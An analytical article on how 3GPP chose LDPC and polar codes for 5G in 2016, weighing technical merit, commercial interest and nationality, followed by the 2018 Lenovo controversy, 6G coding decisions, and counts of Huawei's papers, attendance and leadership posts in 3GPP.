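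Of the 65 organisations that signed at least one of the four proposals, 33 signed two. Of the 28 that signed for polar codes alone, all except CATT also signed for polar with LDPC. The five Indian organisations signed both for LDPC alone and for LDPC with polar. Sony signed for LDPC alone and for LDPC with turbo. According to a note on the LDPC-only paper, Ericsson, a leading supporter of LDPC with turbo, could also accept LDPC alone. MediaTek signed both polar proposals and, according to the Lisbon document list from 3GPP (2016), co-signed a draft by Ericsson, Intel and Qualcomm on the basics of LDPC design. A signature could mean that a company preferred an option or only that it could accept it.

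Before choosing, the group had to agree on what the evidence showed, and the two sides submitted rival lists of observations. A Chinese engineering blog reproduces Huawei's list in *华为主推的Polar Code提案内容* ("Contents of the polar code proposal promoted by Huawei"). Huawei relied partly on its opponents' results. For example, it cited only Nokia for the claim that a polar decoder with a list of four beat LDPC on small blocks. Both sides also cited the same Qualcomm paper on block lengths. Samsung used it to show that LDPC could handle different lengths, and Huawei used it to show that matching every length to the exact bit was impractical with LDPC. Both readings could be right, since a code can offer many lengths without offering all of them. The wording the group finally agreed on recorded concerns about each of the three codes.

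The meeting report then listed the companies' positions on how many codes the data channel should have. For a single code, the options were LDPC and polar, with Huawei as the only company named for polar. For more than one code, the options were LDPC with polar and LDPC with turbo, each with several supporters. This left three possible outcomes: LDPC for everything, or LDPC for long blocks with either polar or turbo codes for short ones. All three used LDPC for long blocks, so the remaining dispute was about short blocks.

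Agreement came at about three in the morning, according to a Lenovo vice-president, Huang Ying, whose account China Policy's *global 5G standards* summarises. It had four parts:

- LDPC would be the code for mobile-broadband data in blocks longer than X bits.
- RAN1 would choose polar, LDPC or turbo codes for blocks of X bits or fewer at its next meeting, on the basis of all the observations, including the overall complexity of implementation.
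- It would also set X at that meeting, between 128 and 1,024 bits, taking complexity into account.
- The codes for control channels and for the other two types of service needed further study.

X mattered a good deal to supporters of polar codes. At 1,024 bits, a second code would have handled all the block lengths for which Huawei had claimed an advantage in August, though not the longer blocks for which it also claimed one in Lisbon, and at 128 bits it would have handled little more than the shortest packets. The agreement also allowed RAN1 to choose LDPC for the short blocks, which would make X irrelevant. None of the four proposals had contained this text. Supporters of LDPC secured the long blocks, and supporters of polar and turbo codes gained another month to argue for the short ones.

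### Reno, November

RAN1 met in Reno from 14 to 18 November, with the short data blocks and the control channel both undecided. Each side could now win something outright, which made a trade possible where it had not been in Lisbon.

Signals Research Group's *The Politics of 5G Standardization* (2016), written by analysts who were there, reports record attendance. In a comment on *5G New Radio NR architecture options* (2016), a post on the mobile standards blog 3G4G, a participant wrote that the group had worked late into the evening on an "exciting way forward". Three companies had presented polar decoders, two with results from dedicated chips and one with software on a programmable processor. The decoders made it harder to argue that polar codes existed only in theory, although they were not commercial products.

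The agreement had two main parts:

- Flexible LDPC would be the only code for mobile-broadband data of every block size, both from the network to the phone and from the phone to the network.
- Polar codes would protect control information in both directions, except perhaps for very short messages, for which repetition or a simple block code might be better.

The boundary X therefore disappeared. The specification (3GPP, 2025) still follows this division, with polar coding, LDPC coding and separate small-block methods for control messages of one bit, two bits and three to 11 bits. A phone often has only one or two bits to send, for instance to report whether a packet arrived intact, and a polar code gives no benefit at that length.

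According to the Chinese blog, the polar proposal adopted in Reno was R1-1613211. Its Chinese co-signatories included ZTE, China Mobile, China Telecom, Coolpad, Hytera, Spreadtrum, Nubia, Oppo and Xiaomi. Lenovo, which had signed for LDPC in Lisbon, supported polar codes in Reno.

Supporters of LDPC got the whole data channel, which carries far more traffic, while supporters of polar codes got nearly the whole control channel, which every 5G phone must be able to decode. Ericsson, LG, NEC, Orange and IMT fared worst, because in Gothenburg they had signed for turbo codes on the data channel and the convolutional code on the control channel, and 5G adopted neither. None of these five is Chinese or American, so describing the outcome as a contest between China and the United States leaves out the companies that lost most.

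Signals Research Group called the result "an agreement of sorts" and noted that the codes for the other two types of service were still undecided.

### Did anyone vote?

The idea that companies voted comes largely from coverage of a dispute in 2018, when Chinese internet users attacked Lenovo for having supported LDPC. TechNode, a site that covers Chinese technology, describes a "first round of voting" in Lisbon, in which companies chose among four options and only Huawei picked polar codes alone. It also describes a vote in Reno that polar codes won. In an open letter, Lenovo's founder, Liu Chuanzhi, called the Reno meeting the "second round of voting". Caixin's *Patriotic Storm Trips Up Lenovo* (2018), which covers the same letter, reports that Lenovo "voiced support" for LDPC in October and then switched. "Voiced support" is more accurate than "voted" for what companies do when they co-sign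 a way forward or state a position in the room.

The supposed ballot probably came from the Lisbon report's list of positions. TechNode's detail about Huawei matches that list, where Huawei was the only name beside polar codes, but not the co-signatures, since 28 organisations had signed for polar codes alone. The list recorded what companies told the meeting when asked how many codes they wanted, and later readers mistook it for the result of a vote.

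A formal vote would also have looked different, because 3GPP votes on one proposal at a time, not on four at once. If the voters had been the 65 organisations that signed in Lisbon, a proposal would have needed 47 votes to reach 71%. The most popular proposal, LDPC with polar, had 33 signatures, and LDPC alone had 29. Companies that had signed nothing could also have voted, so this is a rough guide, but it suggests that either of these two camps could have blocked the other.

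Huang mentions the 71% threshold, which may have added to the confusion, but also stresses that consensus is key and describes the result as a compromise. The secretary-general of a Chinese phone industry group, who attended the meetings, supported this account. No one who was there describes a ballot, and both agreements read like negotiated texts, with exceptions and deferred questions.

### Other errors in popular accounts

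**Polar codes are only a small part of the 5G standard.** They protect only control information, and error correction as a whole is a small part of 5G. According to the Chinese blog, Chinese media first reported Reno as a crushing victory for Huawei, and within days other articles were calling this a misreading. Caixin's *China Finds Place at Global Tech Table with 5G Win* (2016) was more careful, calling polar codes a "core part" of the standard and one of a wide range of technologies in it.

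**The October meeting in Lisbon did not settle the control channel.** The agreement gave LDPC the long data blocks but explicitly left control information for further study. Polar codes had not yet been adopted for any part of 5G when the meeting ended.

**LDPC had both American and non-American backers.** Qualcomm submitted the LDPC paper in Gothenburg. Samsung submitted the one in Lisbon, and 20 of that paper's 29 signatories were based outside the United States.

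**The paper Huawei submitted in Lisbon was not the text adopted in Reno.** The Chinese blog presents Huawei's list of observations, R1-1610667, as the original version of the successful proposal. That list compared polar codes with their rivals, mostly for user data, and proposed no decision. RAN1 chose LDPC for all user data, so it did not accept the conclusion that most of Huawei's comparisons supported.

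**The decisive Reno meeting was number 87, not 91 as China Policy's summary states.** The mistake is understandable because RAN1 returned to Reno a year later for meeting 91, which the document list from 3GPP (2017) dates to 27 November to 1 December 2017.

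## Did merit, commerce or nationality decide the 2016 outcome?

If technical merit decided the outcome, each code should have gone to the job it does best, and companies from every country should have moved towards the code that the latest results favoured. If commerce decided it, companies should have backed codes they held patents on or had built chips for, and firms that do business with each other should have tended to take the same side. If nationality decided it, companies should have sided with others from their own country even when this went against their business interests.

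These predictions often coincide. Chinese phone makers and network operators do a lot of business with Huawei, so commerce and nationality would both lead them to support it. The most useful cases are companies for which the predictions differ, such as Huawei's foreign customers, its Chinese competitors and Chinese companies with LDPC patents.

### What merit explains

Merit explains the choice of LDPC codes for long blocks of user data very well. Only LDPC decoders were both fast and accurate enough, and all but one of the organisations that signed in support of polar codes alone in Lisbon also signed in support of a combination that used LDPC for the long blocks.

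Merit explains the choice of LDPC less well for short blocks of user data. Using a single decoder saves chip area, which justifies the choice, but the error rates Huawei reported could have justified the opposite choice just as easily.

The evidence was even closer for the control channel, where each side's simulations favoured its own code. A neutral engineer could have chosen either polar codes or 4G's convolutional code, so commercial or national loyalties could more easily have influenced the result.

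Merit also does little to explain which companies changed sides between the August and October meetings. Samsung and Sony could read about Huawei's field trial as easily as Xiaomi could. If new results had persuaded companies to switch, some Korean, Japanese or Finnish companies should have done so, but none did.

### The evidence for national blocs

Eight of the 24 organisations that signed for LDPC in August had moved to the polar side by October: all six Chinese signatories, plus MediaTek and InterDigital. If the moves were unrelated to home country, the chance that the eight would include all six Chinese companies is about one in 4,800. This assumes that companies decide independently, which competitors with the same suppliers and customers rarely do. Coincidence is therefore very unlikely, but the companies could still have moved together because of their business ties.

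Chinese organisations supplied a little under two-thirds of the polar camp's signatures in both August and October, so the camp did not become more Chinese as it grew. The LDPC camp's makeup changed much more, and by October Lenovo's was the only Chinese group left in it.

Nationality cannot explain the support for polar codes from foreign companies, which made up a third of the supporters and included European and Canadian operators and several Taiwanese firms. Huawei's opponents also came from many countries, so they were not a national bloc either.

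Commercial interest does not easily explain why ZTE joined the others in backing polar codes, since ZTE competes directly with Huawei for network contracts and had itself reported that LDPC was less complex to implement. ZTE may have had polar designs of its own, or may have expected that a second code for short blocks would be little burden. But a wish to support a technology that other Chinese companies were developing explains its move at least as well.

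Chinese companies also had a place to coordinate. In its October 2016 announcement, Huawei mentioned earlier tests of 5G radio technology within the IMT-2020 (5G) Promotion Group, China's national forum for 5G research. This shows that the companies could have coordinated there, but not that anyone instructed them to. Huang Ying, the Lenovo vice-president whose account China Policy summarises, said that the debates at 3GPP were mainly technical and concerned the interests of companies, not countries. Huang was defending Lenovo at the time and would have had little reason to mention any government involvement.

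The number of Chinese supporters probably mattered most on the control channel. Nineteen Chinese organisations signed at least one of the two polar papers in Lisbon. Nineteen votes would have been just enough to block a proposal if all the signatories had voted, and the polar side also had foreign allies. A group that large could expect some share of the standard in a body that works by consensus. It could not have won the data channel, where the hardware evidence was against it and the LDPC camp was just as large. On the control channel, the evidence was close and the LDPC camp gave up little by conceding. If only Huawei and a few operators had backed polar codes, RAN1 might well have kept the convolutional code.

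### Patents and customers

The basic patents on LDPC codes had expired long before 2016, and many companies hold patents on later improvements. A Google Patents search in ABI Research's *5G NR Coding Schemes* (2022) found that Samsung held the most of these patents but was not dominant, and that Broadcom, Huawei and Marvell were among the other large holders. Patents on polar codes were still in force, and Huawei held the largest share, about 23% of those granted. The big Western network equipment suppliers did not appear among the leading holders.

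ABI Research concludes that Huawei had a financial reason to promote polar codes and its competitors had one to resist them, because a larger role for polar codes would mean more royalties for Huawei and fewer for its competitors. Some positions taken in 2016 fit this. Samsung, which leads the LDPC count, submitted the paper supporting only LDPC in Lisbon. LDPC was also the safer choice for companies with few patents in either code, because no single firm could dominate its licensing.

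But these patent counts are weak evidence about motives in 2016. The search was done six years later, and companies file more patents on a code once it is in a standard, so the counts are partly a result of the 2016 decision. They also include patents on uses outside 5G. ABI Research calls the results indicative and warns that they do not show which patents are essential to the standard. Qualcomm, the main sponsor of LDPC in Gothenburg, had the most pending applications on polar codes by 2022, and Huawei was among the larger holders of LDPC patents. Both companies could therefore expect some income whichever code RAN1 chose.

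Huawei's spending on research is better evidence for commerce because it predates the 2016 decision. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in a speech printed in *Huawei's Eric Xu* that the company first saw Arıkan's paper on 24 July 2008. It began investing in polar codes in 2010, according to everything RF's *Huawei Awards Inventor of 5G Polar Codes for His Contributions to Technology*. TelecomLead's *Huawei presents award to 5G innovator Erdal Arikan* reports that when Huawei gave Arıkan an award in 2018, he credited its directors and engineers with getting the codes from the laboratory into a standard in under ten years. Any company that had worked on a code for six years would have pressed for its adoption, whatever its nationality.

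The labels "Chinese" and "American" also fit the codes' origins poorly. Arıkan is Turkish and wrote his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology under Gallager, the inventor of LDPC codes. Polar codes became the Chinese candidate because a Chinese company paid for their development.

Business relationships explain much of the foreign support for polar codes. Network operators buy equipment from Huawei and may prefer a standard that suits their supplier. MediaTek sells chips to Chinese phone makers, including Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo, and all three moved to the polar side when it did. It isn't clear whether the phone makers influenced MediaTek or MediaTek influenced them, perhaps by telling them that it could build a polar decoder cheaply. MediaTek had backed polar codes for control messages in August, before its customers moved, so it wasn't simply following them.

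Commerce therefore explains more of the individual positions than nationality does, but it doesn't fully explain why every Chinese company that signed in support of LDPC in August stopped backing it within two months. Lenovo is the only Chinese company that later explained its choices publicly.

### The Lenovo affair of May 2018

On 9 May 2018, a post about Lenovo's position in the 5G talks appeared on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, and spread quickly. TechNode (2018) notes that the details seem to have been public since 2016, and Sixth Tone's *China's Tech Luminaries Back Lenovo Amid Public Backlash* reports that people in the industry already knew about them. But the political situation had since changed. The US government had just barred ZTE from buying American components for seven years for breaking the rules on sales to Iran, and ZTE had suspended its main operations. To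 many Chinese readers, a Chinese company that had backed Qualcomm's code over Huawei's now looked disloyal.

Most stories in the Chinese media accused Lenovo of betraying the country's core interest, according to Sixth Tone, and WRAL TechWire (2018) reported that some people called the company a traitor. The anger centred on Lenovo, although ZTE, Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo had signed in support of LDPC in August 2016 and Lenovo had not.

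On 16 May, Lenovo's founder, Liu Chuanzhi, replied in an open letter to employees. Liu, who was 74 and had stopped running the company in 2011, wrote that he had consulted its managers before responding. Lenovo's chairman, Yang Yuanqing, and the president of its parent company, Zhu Linan, also signed the letter. Caixin reports that Liu called the accusations slander and asked people to keep technology and nationalism apart.

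Liu nevertheless defended the company largely in national terms. He said its choices followed two principles, protecting Lenovo's interests and safeguarding the development of the country and its industry. In Lisbon, Lenovo had based its choice on the technology and patents it already had, according to a Beijing News comment on the letter in China Daily's *Normal for firms to vote for technical standards* (2018). In Reno it chose polar codes for the sake of Chinese industry as a whole, Liu wrote, although it had done very little technical work on them. He added that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, had told him he had no complaint, and that they agreed Chinese companies should stand together. The letter ended by calling on employees to unite and win the battle for Lenovo's honour.

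Huawei defended Lenovo. It publicly thanked the company and confirmed in a statement that Lenovo and Motorola Mobility had supported Huawei's proposal at the later meeting. Nearly 100 Chinese companies and their founders also took Lenovo's side, including Jack Ma of Alibaba and Robin Li of the search company Baidu, according to a statement Lenovo sent to Sixth Tone. Ma warned against using political labels to compete.

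Liu's explanation supports the nationality account, but he wrote it while people were accusing his company of treason, so he had a strong reason to stress patriotism. His account of the Lisbon decision is more credible because telling angry nationalists that Lenovo had acted on its own patent interests could only confirm their suspicion. That account is also good evidence that in October 2016 a large Chinese company could still put its commercial interests first.

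According to Huang, Huawei and Lenovo discussed their differences between the Lisbon and Reno meetings, and Lenovo then supported polar codes as part of a compromise. Lenovo may not have changed its mind about the technology, because the argument in Lisbon was about the data channel and the polar proposal in Reno was for the control channel.

The Lenovo affair cannot explain the events of 2016, because the public was not paying attention then. It also does not show that the Chinese government punished Lenovo, since two newspapers under official control published defences of the company. China Daily carried a Beijing News comment that called it normal for firms to promote the standards that benefit them most, and People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, published a commentary urging readers not to dismiss what Lenovo had built over three decades. Caixin Global's *Lenovo Spotlights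 China's Worrisome Mixing of Technology and Nationalism* (2018), by contrast, treats the case as a product of Beijing's habit of mixing business with politics. The two views are compatible, because the government had encouraged pride in national brands, even creating an annual China Brand Day, and had presented 5G as a national project. The day after Liu's letter, the industry ministry and the regulator of state-owned companies issued a guideline to speed up 5G, according to Xinhua Silk Road.

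For Chinese companies, an old technical position could now become a test of loyalty. 3GPP publishes its documents, so anyone can look up which companies signed a proposal. Zhan Jiang, a journalism professor in Beijing, told Sixth Tone that he feared a "spiral of silence", in which people stop voicing unpopular views. An executive who remembered May 2018 might well hesitate to sign a foreign company's proposal against a Chinese competitor.

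Lenovo faced a similar accusation a year later. In May 2019, after President Trump issued an order aimed at cutting Huawei off from American suppliers, Zhihu users claimed that Lenovo would stop doing business with Huawei. TechNode (2019) reports that Lenovo denied the claim and threatened legal action, and that two of the users apologised and deleted their posts.

### 6G as a later test

The choice of codes for 6G gave companies a chance to reconsider polar codes. By 2025 relations between the United States and China were much worse than in 2016, and Huawei had been under US export restrictions for six years. If companies had accepted polar codes only as a political concession, some might have tried to drop the codes.

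In August 2025, RAN1 asked its members which codes they would consider for the downlink control channel in 6G. All 23 responses in 3GPP's *FL summary #2 for AI 11.4.1 on Control Channel Coding* (2025) named polar codes. The respondents included Qualcomm, Apple, AT&T and Intel from the United States, as well as Ericsson, Nokia, LG and NEC, which had all signed in 2016 in support of keeping the convolutional code for control messages.

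The question was not fully open, which makes this agreement less impressive. The plenary had already made LDPC and polar codes the baseline for the study, and Oppo argued that this ruled out looking for an alternative to polar codes. Twelve of the 23 companies added no comment. Of the other 11, only ZTE, China Mobile and InterDigital mentioned how well polar codes perform. Most of the rest wanted to reuse the 5G design or saw no need to change it.

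Reusing a code saves money regardless of its quality. A 6G phone must also work on 5G networks, so it will contain a polar decoder anyway, and a new code for control messages would require more hardware and testing. At the October 2025 meeting, Qualcomm wanted 5G and 6G to share encoder and decoder hardware, Nokia and AT&T also favoured reuse, and Ericsson asked the group to avoid changes worth only a few tenths of a decibel, according to 3GPP's summary of their papers. By that standard, a rival code could be slightly better than polar codes and still be rejected. If RAN1 had kept the convolutional code in 2016, many of the same companies might now be defending it for the same reasons.

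Existing hardware does not protect a code from every challenge, however. Phones already had turbo decoders in 2016, but RAN1 still dropped turbo codes from 5G because they were too slow. In the August 2025 responses, several companies wanted to improve or replace the older block code that 5G uses for uplink control messages of 3 to 11 bits. Qualcomm wrote that a receiver cannot decode many of its combinations of message length and transmitted length. ZTE had found an error floor, and EURECOM, a French research institute, reported that other codes did significantly better. Nobody made comparable complaints about polar codes on the downlink. The block code may be cheaper to replace, but the contrast suggests that polar codes have worked well in practice. The 6G decision therefore partly supports the merit explanation. Polar codes are good enough that no company wants to pay for a replacement,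 but that does not prove they were the best choice in 2016.

Technical merit also affected how far companies supported a code. AT&T supported polar codes for ordinary control messages but wanted more discussion of using them for very long uplink control messages, which can exceed 1,700 bits in 5G. It cited polar codes' worse performance and more complex decoding on large blocks, much the same weaknesses that had kept them off the data channel.

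Companies disagreed more about how much of the 5G polar design to keep, but not along national lines. Huawei and Nokia wanted to keep the entire design for downlink messages of 12 to 140 bits, including the ranking of bit positions by reliability and the way the checksum is spread through the message. Apple wanted to fix only the basic polar transform, the step that makes some positions more reliable and others less, leaving engineers free to redesign the rest to reduce errors, delay and power use. These positions fit the companies' commercial interests fairly well, since Huawei and Nokia sell network equipment built around the existing design, while Apple makes battery-powered phones.

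Companies formed their clearest cross-border alliances over the data channel. 5G builds its LDPC codes from two templates, and some companies wanted a third for 6G to reach higher speeds. In October 2025 Samsung wanted a code that could reach at least 40 gigabits per second, twice the 5G target, and Qualcomm expected 50 on the device side. Verizon, Apple, Qualcomm, Meta, China's three state-owned mobile operators, ZTE and its chip company, Samsung and MediaTek jointly signed a paper on 6G LDPC codes listed in 3GPP's *Session Notes of AI 10.3.1* (2026). Vodafone, Orange, Deutsche Telekom and British Telecom signed a separate paper on channel coding with AT&T and AccelerComm. By the May 2026 meeting in Dalian, T-Mobile and the Chinese group CATT were also backing the third template, according to Olbrich's *6G in Dalian*, an attendee's account.

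RAN1 compared the proposals much as it had in 2016, but with more explicit rules for the hardware. In February 2026 it agreed to measure each candidate against the larger 5G template. Companies were to report how much computation a candidate needed to reach the same error rate, and how strong a signal it needed with the same computation. The group also encouraged estimates of throughput per unit of chip area. According to 3GPP's February summary, Ericsson warned that supporting a third template could enlarge the chip or take capacity from other functions.

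At its June 2026 plenary, 3GPP confirmed the basic choice of codes for 6G, which it settled early because the codes affect hardware. In *Building the 6G standard*, Qualcomm's head of technical standards, Montojo (2026), writes that 6G will keep LDPC for data and polar codes for control, and that 3GPP has agreed on a third LDPC template, mainly to make fast decoders more efficient for their size. Ericsson's *6G standardization timeline, key milestones, and RAN decisions* similarly reports that 6G largely reuses the 5G codes. It describes changes to data coding that simplify the devices, and smaller changes for control information that are still under discussion.

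Huawei signed neither of the two joint papers from February 2026. It filed its own, which proposed testing a third template only if 6G was shown to need one. ZTE and all three Chinese mobile operators could sign a paper with Qualcomm and Apple that Huawei had not signed, ten years after the Lisbon meeting and eight years after the attacks on Lenovo.

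## How large is Huawei's role in 3GPP, and what do the counts measure?

Huawei submits more 5G papers to 3GPP than any other company, about a fifth of the total. It also sends the most people to meetings and has declared the most 5G patents, but it holds only four of the 56 leadership posts, or 7%. Its share therefore varies with the measure, and most of these figures also depend on how the analyst defined what to count.

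### Papers submitted and approved

Contributions to 3GPP are public, so anyone can count them. Many of the published figures come from IPlytics, a German patent-data firm now owned by LexisNexis. *How to count and valuate SEP declarations and contribution data for 5G* (Pohlmann 2021), written by the firm's head, puts Ericsson narrowly ahead of Huawei for all generations of mobile technology since 1998.

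For 5G alone, Huawei comes first in every count. *Mapping the International 5G Standards Landscape and How It Impacts U.S. Strategy* (2021), a study by the Washington think tank ITIF, cites IPlytics figures from 2019. Asia Business Daily's *Huawei Selected as the Company with the Most 5G Patents* gives IPlytics figures for late 2021. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *ABI Research* reports a count that ABI Research made in March 2023.

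| Papers submitted | Counted by | Huawei | Ericsson | Nokia | Qualcomm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All generations, 1998–2021 | IPlytics | 143,531 | 149,760 | 123,240 | 65,753 |
| 5G, 2019 data | IPlytics | 19,473 | 15,072 | – | – |
| Share of 5G papers, late 2021 | IPlytics | 21.6% | 17.5% | 12.9% | – |
| 5G, March 2023 data | ABI Research | 43,753 | 36,375 | 23,112 | 18,471 |

Huawei led Ericsson by 29% in the first of the three 5G counts, 24% in the second and 20% in the third. Ericsson may have been catching up, but the last figure comes from a different analyst, so the trend is uncertain.

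A few large companies write most of the papers. In 2020 the consultancy Strategy Analytics studied 13 companies' work on Releases 15 and 16, the first two releases of 5G. 3GPP had more than 600 members, but these 13 wrote over 78% of the 5G papers and led 77% of the work and study items, according to Fierce Network's *Huawei, Ericsson, Nokia lead in 5G contributions*. Huawei led in overall contributions, Ericsson in chairs and vice-chairs, and Nokia in the share of its papers that 3GPP approved.

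The three analysts each found a different company with the highest approval rate. In IPlytics's 2019 data, Ericsson led with 34%, followed by Qualcomm and Nokia with 33% each and Huawei with 30%. ABI Research put Huawei first, with 15,266 papers approved, or 35%, followed by Nokia with 33%, Ericsson with 32% and Qualcomm with 30%. These four companies are only a few percentage points apart, so a small change in what counts as approved can change their order. Their lead over some other companies is larger and less sensitive to the definition. In ABI Research's data, Samsung had 22% of its papers approved and the Chinese phone maker Vivo 14%.

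The totals vary even more. *Who is Leading the 5G Patent Race?* (Pohlmann, 2023) counts 940,603 papers related to 5G by 2023, while the 11 most active companies in ABI Research's list wrote about 200,000. Smaller contributors cannot account for the difference if 13 companies write over three-quarters of the papers, as Strategy Analytics found. Pohlmann's cumulative count had already reached 212,722 in 2010, years before work on 5G began, so it presumably includes papers on older specifications that 5G later reused. At the other extreme, SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, counts just over 10,000 submissions from Huawei, Ericsson, Nokia and Qualcomm combined by October 2021.

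ITIF tried to judge whether Huawei's share was larger than the company's size would suggest. In 2021 Huawei had about 23% of the approved 5G papers and 31% of the telecommunications equipment market, so by this standard it contributed less than expected. Nokia's shares were about equal, at 14% and 15%. The comparison is rough, since chip and phone makers also write papers but sell little or no network equipment. Still, it shows that a company of Huawei's size would probably file a lot of papers even without any government plan to influence standards.

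### Qualcomm's case against counting papers

Lorenzo Casaccia, who led Qualcomm's standards work at 3GPP, set out the most detailed criticism of these counts in Qualcomm's *Top 5 drawbacks of "contribution counting" in 3GPP*. His simplest point is that a paper correcting a typing error counts as much as one proposing a new way of using the radio spectrum.

Companies can also inflate their numbers. Casaccia writes that a member has split what would normally be one paper into several, and that companies can reward their delegates for the number of papers they submit and get approved. Several working groups responded by allowing each company only one paper per agenda item. In those groups, the count comes closer to measuring how many topics a company covers, which favours large firms with broad businesses. Casaccia adds in Qualcomm's *Is 3GPP contribution counting an indicator of 5G leadership?*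 that 3GPP does not check the quality of submissions the way academic conferences do.

Approval rates do not show whether a company has split its proposals into several papers. If 3GPP accepts three of a company's ten proposals, the approval rate is 30%. If the company divides each proposal into three papers, it files 30 and has nine approved. Both totals triple, but the rate is still 30%. Approval rates also favour companies that file many minor corrections, which other members have little reason to oppose.

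Casaccia's more fundamental objection is that 3GPP specifications usually result from months of negotiation in which companies merge and rewrite one another's ideas, so few papers enter the standard unchanged. The Lisbon agreement of 2016, for example, matched none of the four competing proposals. A count of approved papers would probably omit all four, although the compromise came from options they defined.

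The totals also depend on whether an analyst credits every signatory of a paper or only the first. Pohlmann explains that the first company named usually supplies most of the technology, while the others may contribute little more than their support. The choice of period matters too. Casaccia argues that early work has more influence because later features build on it, so a paper for the first release of 5G may matter more than several for the fourth.

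Qualcomm has a commercial interest in this argument. It files fewer papers than Huawei, Ericsson or Nokia but earns much more from patent licences, and it can justify its prices more easily if people judge companies by the quality of their inventions. Casaccia proposed tracing individual features from the first idea to the final text, and his example was a 4G feature that he presented as proof of Qualcomm's leadership. Even so, the people who produce the counts accept much of his criticism. ABI Research says counting papers is not enough to identify leaders, and Pohlmann advises leaving out non-technical papers.

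Casaccia's method takes more work, but for the 2016 choice of codes it would show Huawei's mixed result, which no total of papers reveals.

Government rewards for filing could distort the numbers further. According to ITIF, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, listed awards for contributions among its concerns about China in 2020, along with the manipulation of papers to maximise their number, coordinated voting, and the use of political influence to recruit supporters. Such awards would make Chinese totals a poor guide to technical strength. They would not necessarily give Chinese companies more influence, because those companies would still have to persuade engineers from competing firms. The extra papers could take up those engineers' time, however, and Casaccia warned that too many papers could slow 3GPP down.

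### Who attends and who becomes a chair

Attendance is harder to inflate than the number of papers submitted to 3GPP because a company must pay each delegate's salary and travel. For *Competition for Leadership Positions in Standards Development Organizations* (2021), Baron and Kanevskaia collected records from 2,720 3GPP meetings between 1999 and early 2019, covering 14,441 people from 985 organisations. Qualcomm and Intel are among the sponsors of Baron's research centre.

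The researchers worked out where people lived, mostly from the phone numbers on attendance lists and the addresses on patents. They also counted vice-chairs as chairs. The results for 2014 to 2017 were:

| Region of residence | Share of attendees | Share of chairs and vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 34% | 59% |
| North America | 24% | 17% |
| China | 19% | 8% |
| Japan | 8% | 10% |
| South Korea | 8% | 1% |
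| Rest of the world | 7% | 5% |

The share of chairs who lived in China was thus less than half the share of attendees who did. North Americans and especially Koreans were also under-represented among the chairs, and Europeans held most of the posts.

Huawei's position differed from that of Chinese participants as a whole. In their later study of rivalry over standards, Baron and Kanevskaia found that Western attendees came from many organisations, whereas a disproportionate share of Chinese attendees worked for Huawei. In the most recent years of their data, Huawei had more attendees than any other company at 3GPP, at the IETF and in the IEEE's Wi-Fi group, and no company had led in all three before. Huawei's staff were also over-represented among chairs, as were those of other large companies. This is compatible with the low Chinese share because the researchers classified people by residence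 and would count a Huawei engineer living in Germany as European.

Baron and Kanevskaia examined 110 chair appointments at 3GPP, comparing each new chair with everyone else who had attended the same group in the previous year. Employees of the five companies with the most attendees, including Huawei, were more likely to be appointed, but this advantage was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for personal experience and patents. Each additional meeting of the group that a person had attended in the previous year multiplied their odds of appointment by about 1.8.

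On average, the chairs had first attended 3GPP nearly 13 years earlier, compared with about eight years for all attendees. They had also attended twice as many meetings and had applied for more than three times as many internationally protected patents in the field in the previous four years.

Strong companies may simply hire the best engineers, so the researchers also followed people whose employer changed, for example because another company bought it. An engineer's abilities do not change on the day of a merger, so if an employer's name helped engineers win elections, their chances should have risen when they joined one of the largest participants. The researchers found no such effect at 3GPP, though they did find one at the IETF, where people officially take part as individuals. The 3GPP test covered only 254 people, so it could easily have missed a small effect.

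These findings make it unlikely that a company can fill leadership posts at will, but it can still hire experienced people. Huawei had recruited far more people with experience of standards bodies than any competitor, and its staff attended meetings more regularly than any other company's. Baron and Kanevskaia therefore expected its share of leadership posts to grow.

### Leadership posts from 2012 to 2025

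SESEC counts chair and vice-chair posts by the home country of the holder's company rather than by where the holder lives. On this basis, Chinese companies held 17% of the posts in 2012, 19% in 2017 and 36% in October 2021. The 2017 share is more than twice what Baron and Kanevskaia found for people living in China at about that time. Part of the difference probably comes from holders who work for Chinese companies in Europe and North America.

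The rise seems to have stopped after 2021. In late 2025, 3GPP (2025) listed the holders of all its posts after a year in which members had filled 17 of the 18 chairs and 30 of the 38 vice-chairs. By company headquarters, the posts divide as follows:

| Companies based in | Chairs | Vice-chairs | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5 | 14 | 19 | 34% |
| Europe | 4 | 10 | 14 | 25% |
| United States | 5 | 6 | 11 | 20% |
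| South Korea | 3 | 4 | 7 | 13% |
| Japan | 0 | 4 | 4 | 7% |
| US subsidiary of a Chinese group (Motorola Mobility) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2% |

If Lenovo's Motorola Mobility is counted as Chinese, the Chinese share is 36%, the same as in 2021. Motorola Mobility's delegate, Jacob John, began a record sixth term as chair of the group that writes tests for phones, a post that can be counted as Chinese or American depending on the definition used.

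Samsung had the most posts of any company, with six, followed by Huawei, Ericsson and Qualcomm with four each. China Mobile, China Telecom, Nokia and NTT Docomo had three each. In 2021 Samsung had seven and Huawei six. Huawei's loss of two posts is contrary to what Baron and Kanevskaia had expected, but it could easily be chance. Nine other companies based in China, including the three state-owned operators and Tencent, held 15 posts between them. The chair of RAN1 now comes from China Mobile's design institute, and the previous chair came from Samsung.

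3GPP's rules on regional balance also affect these numbers. A region with exactly one post in each of the 18 groups would have 18 of the 56 posts, or 32%. Chinese companies have 34%, spread over 15 groups. So their share may show little more than that they now have a credible candidate for almost every group, though that is still a big change from 2012.

A Chinese candidate in a contested election also needs foreign support. In October 2021, China had 185 of 3GPP's 764 memberships, more than any other country but only 24% of the total. Winning on the first ballot takes 71% of the vote, so even if every Chinese member voted for the same person, that candidate would need most of their votes from other countries.

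Counting chairs and vice-chairs together hides the difference in their importance. ITIF counted the posts held since 2011 in the groups responsible for services and the overall system, assigning subsidiaries to the parent company's region. Chinese companies had held 11 chairs and 26 vice-chairs, while North American companies had held five chairs and 50 vice-chairs. The Chinese companies had therefore held more chairs but fewer posts overall.

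A company also does not control the post its employee holds, since chairs must act impartially. A post can also move to another company when its holder changes employers. In March 2025 the radio plenary elected Jerome Vogedes as a vice-chair representing AT&T, according to 3GPP's *TSG RAN elects its new leadership team* (2025). By the end of the year, 3GPP listed Vogedes, still a vice-chair, under T-Mobile, so both companies' counts of posts had changed without an election.

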